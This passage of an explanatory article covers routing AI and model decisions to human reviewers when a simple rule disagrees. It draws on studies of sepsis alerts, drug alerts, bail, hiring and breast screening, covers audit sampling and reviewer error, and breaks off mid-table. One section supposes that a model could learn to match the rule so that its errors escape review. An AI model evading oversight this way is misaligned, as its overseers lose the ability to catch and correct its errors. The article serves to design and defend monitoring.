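Predicting where a person would disagree with an AI can also be a poor guide to where review is valuable. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. An AI scored each paper on ten aspects, and the researchers tried to predict the reviewers' average overall score using human judgements on only a few of them. With two aspects, choosing those with the largest predicted gap between AI and human judgements gave an average error 0.08 to 0.14 points larger than choosing by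 the value of human review. That is a substantial loss, since going from one model's scores alone to human judgements on all ten aspects reduced the error only from about 0.70 to about 0.48.

These invented scores show how it can happen:

| Paper | Clarity: AI | Clarity: person | Novelty: AI | Novelty: person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
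| 4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The AI's clarity scores are always 0.3 higher than the person's, so subtracting 0.3 reproduces the person's scores exactly. Its novelty scores differ from the person's by an average of only 0.15, but they don't indicate which papers are novel. A reviewer's time is therefore better spent on novelty, provided that novelty affects the final decision. The lending model's overestimate of risk for one group was the same kind of error as the AI's overestimate of clarity.

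Tan and colleagues used another AI to extract the human judgements from existing reviews, so they haven't shown that real reviewers would make better decisions this way. They also chose between aspects of a paper rather than between papers. Their warning about consistent bias should still apply to a disagreement trigger whose flags nearly all go in one direction.

### Auditing the cases on which the rule and the model agree

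To estimate how many errors the rule and the model share, people have to check a random sample of the cases on which the two agree. Suppose they check 300 and find no errors. If 1% of such cases were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. They can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same limit for other sample sizes:

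| Cases checked, with no errors found | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Reviewers can estimate recall from an audit that does find errors. In the earlier example with 300 shared errors, the rule and the model agreed on 8,600 of 10,000 cases, and reviewers found 200 model errors among the flagged ones. If an audit of 300 agreed cases finds ten errors, the estimated number of shared errors is 10/300 × 8,600, or about 287. The trigger then catches 200 of about 487 errors, a recall of 41%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 28% to 59%, but it excludes the 85% recall that independent errors would give.

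Koomullil (2026), in *Counting Under Disagreement*, had a rule-based classifier and three language models decide whether each of 121,070 descriptions of US grants was for research, while people labelled a sample of 651. The three language models were all wrong on the same 3.8% of the sample, compared with the 0.2% expected if their errors had been independent.

A small audit can leave the defect rate very uncertain. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), experts checked the reference answers in a test of database queries. They found defects in 40 of 73 answers that an AI had flagged as suspect, and in three of 40 drawn from a group that no earlier check had examined. The 95% interval for the defect rate in that group runs from 1.6% to 20.4%.

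Auditors also need better evidence than the systems they are checking have. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), models from three families missed 57 of 110 defective items in all twenty readings. For 44 of the 57, two raters agreed that the written specification didn't determine the right answer, so rereading it was unlikely to help.

The sample should be drawn before anyone knows what the checkers concluded. *PaperAnchor* (2026) did this with 300 numbers that AI writing agents had added or changed in draft papers. A person recomputed 122 of them from the raw data and judged 13 to be wrong. A program that recalculated the numbers had caught 11 of those 13, and a language-model auditor had caught two. The counts are small, but they show that a simple check can catch more errors than a capable model when the check can test the answer directly.

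### Splitting a review budget

None of these studies tests a complete plan for dividing reviews among the methods, so an organisation has to start with a reasonable guess and adjust it. It should first set aside the subjects that a person must always check. Tan and colleagues recommend this because their method never selected ethics, which fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed.

Suppose a team can then review 1,000 of 10,000 decisions a month. It might begin with:

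- **350 disagreements**, starting with the largest gaps in the more harmful direction
- **350 cases with the lowest model confidence**, or the highest predicted benefit from review if the team has enough records to estimate it
- **300 random audits** of cases on which the rule and the model agree, including some that the model is sure about

If a case is on both of the first two lists, the team can use the spare review for the next case down. After a few months, the team should compare how many decisions reviewers corrected from each list, especially among the lowest-ranked cases they reached, and move reviews to the more productive list. If a free difficulty estimate would have found as many errors as the rule, the team should give the rule's share of reviews to cases chosen by that estimate.

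The random audits can fall to 100 a month once the error rate looks stable, since three months of audits still add up to 300 cases. They should return to 300 a month after any update to the model. They shouldn't stop, partly because they discourage people from exploiting a known rule. Reviewing unflagged cases can also lower the error rate. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for food benefits in the US. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing the flagged cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions to the target error rate. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised that number to 25.

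A pilot audit can show where more checking is needed. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), an AI labelled LinkedIn records, and people checked 350 of them, some with the label and some without. They found that the AI had missed 62 records it should have labelled and had wrongly labelled eight. The next round of audits therefore went to the unlabelled records. A lender could use a pilot audit to choose between checking more approvals and checking more refusals, provided it can reliably judge the refusals.

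An audit can give some cases a higher chance of selection than others. Koomullil gave descriptions a higher chance if they covered more money and the predicted label was more doubtful. With 100 labels, this cut the error in the estimated total by 42% compared with sampling by money alone. But the confidence intervals were too narrow unless every description kept some minimum chance of selection. A team that audits large loans more often should therefore keep a minimum chance for small ones and record the chance it gave each loan. To estimate the overall error rate, the team then weights each audited loan by the inverse of its chance, so a loan with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten loans.

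## False alarms and what reviewers do with flagged cases

A disagreement trigger only sends cases to a reviewer, who then has to decide them. The reviewer will correct some of the model's errors, miss others, and sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. If the wrong replacements outnumber the corrections, the organisation makes more mistakes with the trigger than without it.

### The reviewer's break-even

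A trigger's precision is the share of flagged cases that the model gets wrong. If a reviewer decides those cases instead, review of yes-or-no decisions reduces errors only if the reviewer's error rate on the flagged cases is lower than the trigger's precision.

In the earlier example of 10,000 decisions with independent errors, the weaker model makes 500 errors and the trigger flags 1,850 cases. A reviewer who is wrong on 10% of the flagged cases makes 185 mistakes. Nobody reviews the 75 cases where the rule and the model make the same error, so the final total is 260, about half the original. The better model makes 100 errors, but the trigger still flags 1,570 cases, and the same reviewer makes 157 mistakes. With the 15 shared errors, review raises the total from 100 to 172.

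| Model's error rate | Errors without review | Break-even (precision) | Errors if reviewers are wrong on 10% of flags | Errors if reviewers are wrong on 2% of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 23% | 260 | 112 |
| 1% | 100 | 5.4% | 172 | 46 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.6% | 152 | 32 |

With the better model, 1,485 of the 1,570 flags are false alarms. The reviewer doesn't get worse from one row to the next, but now sees many more right answers they could make wrong than errors they could fix. Even a reviewer who fixes four in five of the 85 errors has to leave more than 95% of the right answers alone to avoid adding more errors than they fix.

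Before opening a file flagged with the better model, a reviewer should assume the model is about 17 times as likely to be right as wrong. Overturning its decision therefore requires evidence that is more than 17 times as likely to appear when the model is wrong than when it is right. With the weaker model, a ratio of 3.4 is enough. After an organisation upgrades its model, reviewers may therefore do harm by acting on hunches that were previously worth following.

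The organisation can guard against wrong overturns by requiring a second reviewer to agree before anyone overturns the better model's decision. Suppose each reviewer independently misjudges 10% of the model's errors and 10% of the false alarms. The first reviewer wants to overturn about 225 decisions, and only those go to a colleague. Both reviewers would overturn about 69 of the 85 model errors and only 15 of the 1,485 correct decisions, so total errors fall to 46. The gain would be smaller in practice because real reviewers tend to find the same cases hard, but 225 extra reviews is little added work.

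### How many false alarms people get

Hospitals and banks have the longest experience of reviewing alerts. Most of their alerts come from one system rather than a disagreement between two, but the reviewer's job is much the same.

The best-known example is a model from Epic Systems, a US hospital-records software company. It predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model raised an alert in 6,971 of them (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), so about 12% of the alerts were correct. Its AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than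 claimed*.

Doctors learned nothing new from many of the correct alerts. The model identified only 183 sepsis patients who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. They set the alert threshold in each system so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases. With the new version, 13% to 26% of patients with an alert developed sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% with the old one. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92.

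But the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. The burden looks very different if each score above the threshold counts as an alert:

| What counts as a correct alert | Alerts for each correct one |
|---|---|
| Sepsis within 4 hours | 24–69 |
| Sepsis within 12 hours | 21–35 |
| Sepsis at any time during the stay | 4–8 |

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a similar comparison for the new version. Of its alerts, 14.5% were correct when counted by patient and about 4% when counted by individual prediction, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. A disagreement trigger that runs whenever a patient's readings change will have the same problem, so a hospital should report both figures.

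Reviewers' actions can also affect the figures. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection if doctors ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the alert look correct. The researchers found no rise in the recorded rate of sepsis after the hospitals switched versions, so the effect was probably small. But any organisation that judges flags by what reviewers did next has this problem to some extent.

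The figures for drug interaction alerts are even worse. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, estimate that doctors override 79.8% of these alerts, meaning they dismiss the alert and prescribe the drug anyway. The rate in individual studies ranges from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) puts the rate at 90%, based on 16 articles.

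A doctor who overrides an alert may still agree with it and act on it. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined a year of alerts at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia. Doctors overrode 6,551 of 7,098 alerts (92.2%). The most common reason they gave was that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%), followed by adjusting the dose as recommended (27.1%). If they did what they said, many of the overridden alerts had worked.

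Banks use software that raises alerts about possible money laundering. According to the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, the US banks in its survey reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, or about one for every 25 alerts. Among banks that kept records, law enforcement followed up a median of 4% of the reports. A paper on the website of Swift, the bank messaging network, puts the share of false alerts at roughly 70% to 95%, though it warns that such data are hard to collect. Neither source measures precision well, because several alerts can lead to one report and nobody finds out whether most of the dismissed customers were laundering money.

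Better detection can reduce false alarms even as the total number of alerts rises. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a model for finding money mules, people who pass criminals' money through their own accounts. When the model replaced a set of rules, monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302, and the share that proved useful rose from 61% to 89%. Useful alerts therefore rose from about 129 to about 269 a month, while useless ones fell from about 82 to about 33. A bank that kept the old rules running as a check would need to know whether they still found any mules that the model missed. It can't learn that from these figures, because they cover only accounts that one of the systems flagged.

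### Does attention fall as alarms multiply?

Hospital staff often blame *alert fatigue* for these override rates. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish two meanings of the term. People may have too much information to sort through at once, or they may gradually stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. The remedy for overload is to send fewer uninformative alerts, while changing how an alert looks might help if people have stopped noticing it.

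The researchers analysed records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York, who received 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. For each additional reminder per visit, they were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that they had already seen about the same patient that year. The number of patients they saw made no difference.

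They found no sign that people gradually stopped noticing reminders, as acceptance of six newly introduced ones did not decline over time. However, they cite another study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

Something other than inattention may explain the link between repeated reminders and acceptance. A doctor who dismisses the third reminder about the same vaccine may know that the patient has refused it twice. Ancker and colleagues had too many alerts to judge which were useful, so they used repetition as a stand-in for low value. They also compared clinicians without randomly assigning how many reminders each received, so those who received more may have had different patients.

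A high override rate is therefore poor evidence of fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only one of 22 systematic reviews said how to tell whether alert fatigue was present. They recommend measuring a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. This requires someone to judge which responses were appropriate, and the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90% in the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed.

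Asking reviewers whether they feel tired may not reveal a problem with false alarms. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some staff reported less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them. A manager could easily mistake that lower fatigue for a sign that the system works well.

An organisation can measure reviewers' attention directly by adding past cases with known answers to the queue, without telling reviewers which cases these are. The test cases should include both model errors and false alarms, because otherwise a reviewer who overturns everything would get a perfect score. If reviewers corrected 80% of the model errors in the test cases in January and 55% in June, they have become less attentive or the test cases have become harder. Using cases of similar difficulty each time helps to rule out harder cases as the explanation.

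The effect of inattentive reviewers depends on what happens to a flagged case when nobody acts on it. Suppose reviewers let half the flagged decisions stand without reading them, and are still wrong on 10% of the ones they do read. With the weaker model in the example, total errors rise from 260 to about 380. With the better model, they fall from 172 to about 136, because reviewers can't overturn a correct decision in a file they don't read. That drop is a reason to close the queue or improve the review rather than pay people to leave cases unread.

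### When people overrule a formula

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a justified override in 1954. A formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on a particular evening, and such predictions are usually right. But someone who knows the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. A broken leg is too rare for the formula to include, easy to verify, and almost decisive. Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned in 1989 that people who are free to overrule a formula tend to find too many such exceptions.

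In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire whom they liked. New employees stayed about 15% longer after the firms began using the test. But the managers who most often chose a yellow applicant over an available green one hired employees who left sooner. If those managers had seen something important that the test missed, their employees should have stayed longer.

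*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail decisions in which judges see an algorithm's risk score but can overrule it. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm. They appeared to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking events. An average over all the judges would hide this minority, whose overrides improved on the algorithm's recommendations.

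Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were much better at recognising bad scores. They decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of a risk score based on county records. For a time, a technical fault gave some cases the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated those scores and found that the workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

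The call workers had information that the score lacked. They heard the caller and could look up the family's history themselves, so a faulty score was likely to conflict with something they had heard or read. A reviewer who sees only the inputs that the rule and the model have already used is much less able to notice an error.

New information can be too weak to justify overriding a test. The hiring managers had met the applicants, so they had information the test didn't capture. But an impression from an interview is rarely nearly as decisive as a broken leg, and the managers seem to have given it too much weight.

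The call workers were also looking for more than the score predicts. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, explain that such scores predict whether the authorities will remove a child from home. Call workers want to know whether the child is at risk, and many children at risk need help but not removal. The researchers found groups of cases that call workers treated as high risk and the models did not. If the county judged overrides only by whether a child was later removed from home, it would count some good decisions as mistakes. The visit can also reduce the danger, so a correct warning can look unnecessary afterwards.

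### Doctors and AI

Recent medical studies show that people give AI systems too little weight in some settings and too much in others. Breast screening is unusually similar to a disagreement trigger. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial in Stockholm, two radiologists and an AI system each assessed the mammograms of about 55,000 women. If any of the three flagged a mammogram as suspicious, radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to recall the woman for further tests.

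*Human–AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) compared these discussions by who had flagged the mammogram. When only the AI had flagged it, the radiologists recalled about 5% of the women, and about 22% of those recalled had cancer. When only one radiologist had flagged it, they recalled about 14%, of whom about 3% had cancer. At these rates, 1,000 AI-only flags would lead to around 50 recalls and around ten detected cancers, and 1,000 flags from a single radiologist would lead to around 140 recalls and around five detected cancers.

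The radiologists apparently demanded stronger evidence when the flag came from the AI. They may have been right to dismiss most of its flags, since an AI can pick up marks that a person can see are harmless. But the high rate of cancer among the flagged women they recalled suggests that they could have recalled more, and that some of the dismissed flags may have been early cancers. Only later follow-up of the dismissed cases can show whether they were.

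Doctors in Pakistan made the opposite mistake. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors trained in using AI a set of written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into some of the advice. Those doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with about 85% for the rest.

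General advice to trust the model more, or less, would therefore help in one hospital and hurt in another. An organisation has to find out whether its own reviewers trust the model too much or too little. It can compare how often they side with the model in flagged cases to how often the model is right in those cases. If the model is right in 95% of flagged cases and reviewers side with it in 70%, they are overruling it far too often.

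### A judgement before either answer

How an organisation presents a flagged case can affect how reviewers settle it. One option is to hide the rule's and the model's answers until the reviewer has read the file and recorded a decision. The reviewer then sees both answers and can change the decision, and the organisation keeps both versions.

In *Correcting User Decisions Based on Incorrect Machine Learning Decisions*, Goldberg, Salnikov and colleagues (2024) tested something like this with a checker that was less accurate than the people using it. Boston University students listened to ten-second song clips and named the artist. They then heard each clip again with a machine's answer and could change their own.

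| Machine's accuracy | Students | Students' first answers | Students' final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66.7% | 239 | 77.5% | 83.1% |
| 75% | 228 | 81.0% | 87.6% |
| 80% | 173 | 85.4% | 90.7% |

The final answers were more accurate than either the machine's or the students' first answers. The researchers attribute this to students thinking again after a conflict. This supports the idea that a fairly crude rule can help a more accurate reviewer.

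The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The students heard the clip twice, and no comparison group heard it twice without the machine's answer, so some of the improvement may have come from the repetition. In the test with the least accurate machine, students who started well above the machine's accuracy also got slightly worse, falling from 94.7% to 92.3%, while those who started well below it rose from 37.6% to 62.2%. Expert reviewers may resemble the students who got worse.

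Nothing depended on the students' answers, and only they knew when they had changed their minds. Goldberg and colleagues suspect that the results would differ if a record of the disagreement could harm someone's career. An organisation needs such records to measure its reviewers' accuracy. It should use them to improve the review, and tell reviewers that changing a first answer won't count against them.

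*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2025), a trial with 70 clinicians, found no clear advantage in withholding the AI's opinion until clinicians had given their own. On diagnostic cases, those who saw the AI's opinion at the start scored about 85%, those who gave their own opinion first scored about 82%, and those with only conventional resources scored about 75%. The AI was very accurate on these cases, so following it was usually a good idea. In a queue of flagged cases, the model may be wrong much more often, which would make it riskier for reviewers to start from its answer.

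Recording reviewers' first judgement also shows how well they do unaided, whether or not it improves accuracy. If their first decisions are wrong on 4% of flagged cases and their final ones on 7%, something in the presentation is misleading them. An organisation with enough cases could randomly assign some to each format and compare the results. The blind format takes longer, so it makes most sense where flags are few and the stakes are high.

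### Reasons and evidence

Once the reviewer has made a first judgement, the screen should show exactly where the rule's answer came from, which is easy with a points score. For example, a nurse who sees "breathing rate 3 points, oxygen 2, pulse 2" instead of only "NEWS2 total 7" knows which three readings to repeat.

The analysts in *Detection, Attribution, Narration* reported that short explanations written by a language model made alerts easier to sort. The explanations also included warning signs the analysts did not normally look for. The analysts' comments don't show whether their decisions became more accurate, though. A fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, so the explanation should cite facts the reviewer can check.

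Reviewers also need to know when each system tends to fail. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied how people learn this. Paid volunteers played a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. They earned four cents for accepting a correct judgement, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for checking the object themselves. Accepting Marvin's judgement therefore made money on average only when it was more than 80% likely to be right.

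In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One player first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and only later realised that colour didn't matter. Players did better when Marvin's mistakes followed a simple pattern, and generally worse when they saw more features of each object.

These players found out after every round whether they had been right. Underwriters may wait two years to find out, and many reviewers never do. The organisation can partly make up for this by showing reviewers the model's record on similar cases. Next to a flag, it might show that the model was right in 284 of the last 300 such cases, and that most of its 16 errors involved an out-of-date address. The reviewer then knows how much evidence it takes to overrule the model and where to look for it.

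When precision is low, a sensible policy is to let reviewers overturn the model's decision only if they can name a fact it did not have. A call worker might write that the caller saw a bruise, and an underwriter might write that the employer confirmed a higher salary. This would prevent many overrides that rest on an impression. It would also stop reviewers from correcting a model that had the right facts but weighed them badly, so a reviewer with no new fact should be able to send the case to a colleague.

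Reviewers should also be able to wait instead of choosing between the rule's answer and the model's. In the money-mule system, analysts could watch an account for a few weeks if it showed warning signs but the payments were still small. A nurse can repeat the readings in an hour. Waiting often does less harm than a wrong decision either way, as long as someone is responsible for looking again.

### Costs, direction and volume

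The break-even in errors counts every mistake equally, which can be misleading when some are far worse than others. In the Swedish heart study, the AI model was negative and the ST-elevation rule positive for 462 patients, of whom seven had a blocked artery. Suppose reviewers caught all seven but also wrongly sent 10% of the other 455 for an emergency angiogram. They would fix seven errors and make about 46 new ones. This would still reduce total harm if a missed blockage is more than about 6.5 times as harmful as a needless angiogram, before counting the reviewers' time.

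Before it sets the thresholds, the organisation should use its own cases to do this sum for each direction of disagreement. Wong and colleagues found that the sepsis score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 in one health system and 37 in another. A hospital that copied its threshold from elsewhere could miss or flag far more patients than it expected.

Once the thresholds are set, reviewers should see each problem only once. The trigger can combine repeated flags on the same case and reopen it only if the gap between the rule and the model grows or new information arrives. Wong and colleagues estimated that silencing further sepsis alerts for eight hours after each one would greatly reduce the number of alerts but not make the remaining ones more accurate. Eight hours could be too long for a patient whose condition is changing quickly, so a sharp rise in risk should end the silence.

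Reviewers will probably dismiss a flag quickly if it interrupts another task or goes to someone who can't act on it. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a patient's record "with a very specific goal" and being asked to deal with something else. A separate queue with a named owner avoids both problems for flags that can wait.

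A daily cap on cases keeps reviewers from rushing. If a careful review takes 15 minutes, four people each reviewing for six hours a day can handle 96 cases. Sending them 150 would leave less than ten minutes for each, which may not be enough to call an employer or repeat a test. It is better to send the 96 with the highest expected benefit and record the rest as unreviewed. If the remaining 54 include cases that could cause serious harm, the organisation needs more reviewers or limits on what the model decides on its own.

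### When reviewers keep dismissing the same flag

If reviewers repeatedly dismiss one kind of flag, the rule may need an exception. In Medina, some doctors overrode drug alerts because the patient had already tolerated the combination. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* similarly uses records that a patient has tolerated a drug to find allergy alerts that are probably false. Adding this check to a hospital's rule spares doctors from dismissing the same alert at every visit. The paper warns that overriding false alerts can become a habit, leading doctors to dismiss true ones too.

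To find such patterns, the organisation has to record why reviewers dismiss flags. "Will monitor" is a common reason for overriding drug alerts, but O'Sullivan and colleagues found that it is little help in judging whether fatigue played a part. A short list of specific reasons, such as "reading was wrong", "normal for this patient", "rule doesn't apply" and "model had newer information", would be more useful because each calls for a different fix.

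A flag that reviewers often dismiss may still be useful, as the asthma points in the pneumonia example showed. Before changing anything, someone who knows the subject should examine a sample of the dismissed cases, including what treatment the patients received and what happened to them.

If reviewers were right to dismiss the flags, the organisation can write a narrow exception to the trigger and test it on past cases to see which of the model's errors the trigger would no longer flag. It should still send reviewers a small random share of the cases the exception covers. Otherwise nobody will notice if the model changes and starts making errors in those cases.

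## Whether a known rule can be exploited

The calculations so far assume that nobody changes their behaviour because of the rule. But a rule simple enough for a clerk to audit is also easy to predict, and three parties might adapt to it once it has been in use for a while. The people it judges may arrange their affairs to satisfy it. The organisation that owns the model may tune the model to avoid reviews, which cost money and delay business. The model may also learn to give answers that match the rule, because those answers attract less scrutiny.

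### How many errors can go unflagged

If any difference between the rule's answer and the model's raises a flag, a model's error goes unflagged only when the rule gives the same wrong answer. Unflagged errors therefore can't outnumber the rule's errors. This limit holds however capable the model is and whatever its owner wants, as long as neither can alter the rule's inputs or answers.

In the earlier example of 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, the rule is wrong on 1,500. Here is what happens with four different models:

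| Model | Errors | Flags | Errors flagged | Errors unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errs independently of the rule | 500 | 1,850 | 425 | 75 |
| Errs only where the rule does | 500 | 1,000 | 0 | 500 |
| Copies the rule | 1,500 | 0 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Never errs | 0 | 1,500 | 0 | 0 |

A model that copied the rule would raise no flags and make three times as many errors as the independent model. A model that erred only where the rule did would be harder to spot. Reviewers would read 1,000 flagged files, find no model errors and probably conclude that the model was excellent, although it would be wrong as often as the independent model.

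Even a perfect model would disagree with the rule 1,500 times, once for each of the rule's mistakes, so a model that raises fewer flags must be making some of the same mistakes. In the earlier notation, the share of flagged cases is *m* + *r* − 2*c*, which is below *r* exactly when *c* is more than half of *m*. So if the flag rate is lower than the rule's error rate, the trigger is missing more than half of the model's errors.

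To use this test, an organisation needs a recent estimate of the rule's error rate, which it can get from its reviews and random audits. A low flag rate is a reason to investigate, especially if the rate drops suddenly after an update. It doesn't prove that anyone cheated, since a model can learn the rule's mistakes from shared records.

The limit applies to the number of unflagged errors, not to their cost. Suppose the independent model's 75 unflagged errors cost $1,000 each, or $75,000 in total. Another model might also make 75 unflagged errors, but on the largest loans that the rule wrongly approves, at $20,000 each, or $1.5 million in total. A lender can reduce this danger by having a person review every loan above a certain size, regardless of the rule's decision.

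The limit on the number of errors also disappears if the trigger allows small gaps. Suppose it flags only risk estimates that differ from the rule's by more than five percentage points. A model that started in exact agreement with the rule could lower all 10,000 estimates by four points without any being flagged.

### People who know the cut-off

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government. Some customers keep their deposits just below that amount, which is a crime if they do it to avoid the report. Customers with something to hide have more reason than others to learn the threshold. The law therefore requires banks to add up a customer's cash transactions over a day and to report suspicious patterns of smaller ones.

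If deposits between $9,000 and $10,000 are much more common than those just above or below that range, some customers are probably avoiding the threshold. But this doesn't show which customers they are, because a shop that takes $9,500 on an ordinary Saturday will also make a deposit in that range.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt et al., 2016) models the general problem as a game. The designer publishes a rule, and each person then changes facts about themselves if the benefit of a favourable decision outweighs the burden of the change. The designer does best with a rule that accounts for these changes, which may not be the rule that best fits past records.

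The scorecard from the lending example approves anyone with 85 points. An applicant with a five-year credit history, no missed payments and 85% of their card limits in use gets 75. If those limits total $10,000, repaying $700 lowers the share in use to 78%. That adds 10 points, and the lender approves the loan, although the applicant is hardly any less likely to default.

If most applicants can gain ten points this cheaply, the lender could raise the cut-off to 95. But it would then refuse good applicants who don't know about the repayment or can't afford the $700. It would do better to give more weight to facts that are hard to change, or that people can change only by becoming safer borrowers, such as two years without a missed payment.

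With a disagreement trigger, gaming the rule matters most when the model is already wrong. If the model approves a bad loan and the rule refuses it, the case goes to an underwriter. But if the applicant has gamed the rule by picking up enough points to pass, the two agree and no underwriter reviews the case.

### Banks that estimate their own risk

The best evidence on how owners behave comes from banks. Regulators require banks to hold capital to absorb losses, and to hold more of it for riskier loans. The Basel I agreement of 1988 sorted assets into a few broad categories with fixed weights. This gave banks a reason to choose the riskier loans within a category, which earned more and needed no extra capital. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks estimate risk with their own models once a supervisor had approved them, so a lower estimate meant a lower capital requirement.

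Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested whether this affected the estimates. German supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates determined the capital requirement for only some of its loans. Two banks could also lend to the same firm, with the estimate affecting capital at only one of them. Both banks were supposed to estimate the firm's chance of defaulting within a year.

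For the same firm in the same year, estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they affected capital. Losses on those loans were similar or higher. Interest rates were too, which suggests the banks knew about the risk. Using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement for the loans under the new approach by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

Banks understated risk most where they had most to gain, for example when they were short of capital. The understatement was worse for loans made after the reform. Banks don't seem to have simply lowered their risk estimates for existing loans, because those estimates didn't change significantly when a loan moved to the new approach. Behn and colleagues compare the result to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it, and they don't allege fraud.

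A trigger applied to one loan at a time would probably have missed this bias. The median estimate was 0.38%, and 22% to 29% of that is only about a tenth of a percentage point. A threshold low enough to flag a gap that small would flag almost everything. The bias is visible only in the average over many loans. An organisation should therefore track the average gap between its rule and its model, including its direction, as well as flagging large individual gaps.

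Banks may understate risk less when supervisors can compare their estimates with outside ones. The bias was smaller for firms with a published credit rating, but only 0.1% of the firms had one, so this is weak evidence.

*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared banks' risk estimates for the same large loans, which several banks had funded together. The data cover 14,870 loans and 15 banks in the US from 2010 to 2013. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk than the median for the same loan. The estimated chance of default could differ by as much as one percentage point between a bank with little capital and one with plenty. For a typical loan, that difference could change the risk-weighted amount, on which the capital requirement is based, by 33%.

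Strategic reporting by the banks with less capital explains the pattern better than optimism does. The pattern was concentrated in loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less, and it remained after the researchers allowed for lasting differences between banks. The estimates from banks with less capital were also less closely related to the interest rates they charged.

Plosser and Santos warn that formally comparing banks' estimates could distort them, because a bank might report what it expects the other banks to report. A supervisor would then see fewer disagreements and learn less from them. The owner of a lending model could similarly tune it towards a rule that the owner knows a regulator will run.

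Estimates of trading losses are easier to check, because the outcome arrives the next day. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted how often large banks lost more in a day than a level that their own models gave only a 1% chance of exceeding. With an accurate model, this should happen 0.63 times in a quarter of 63 trading days. Across 497 quarterly observations it happened 0.54 times on average, which looks reassuring until the period is split up:

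| Period | Average breaches per quarter | Expected |
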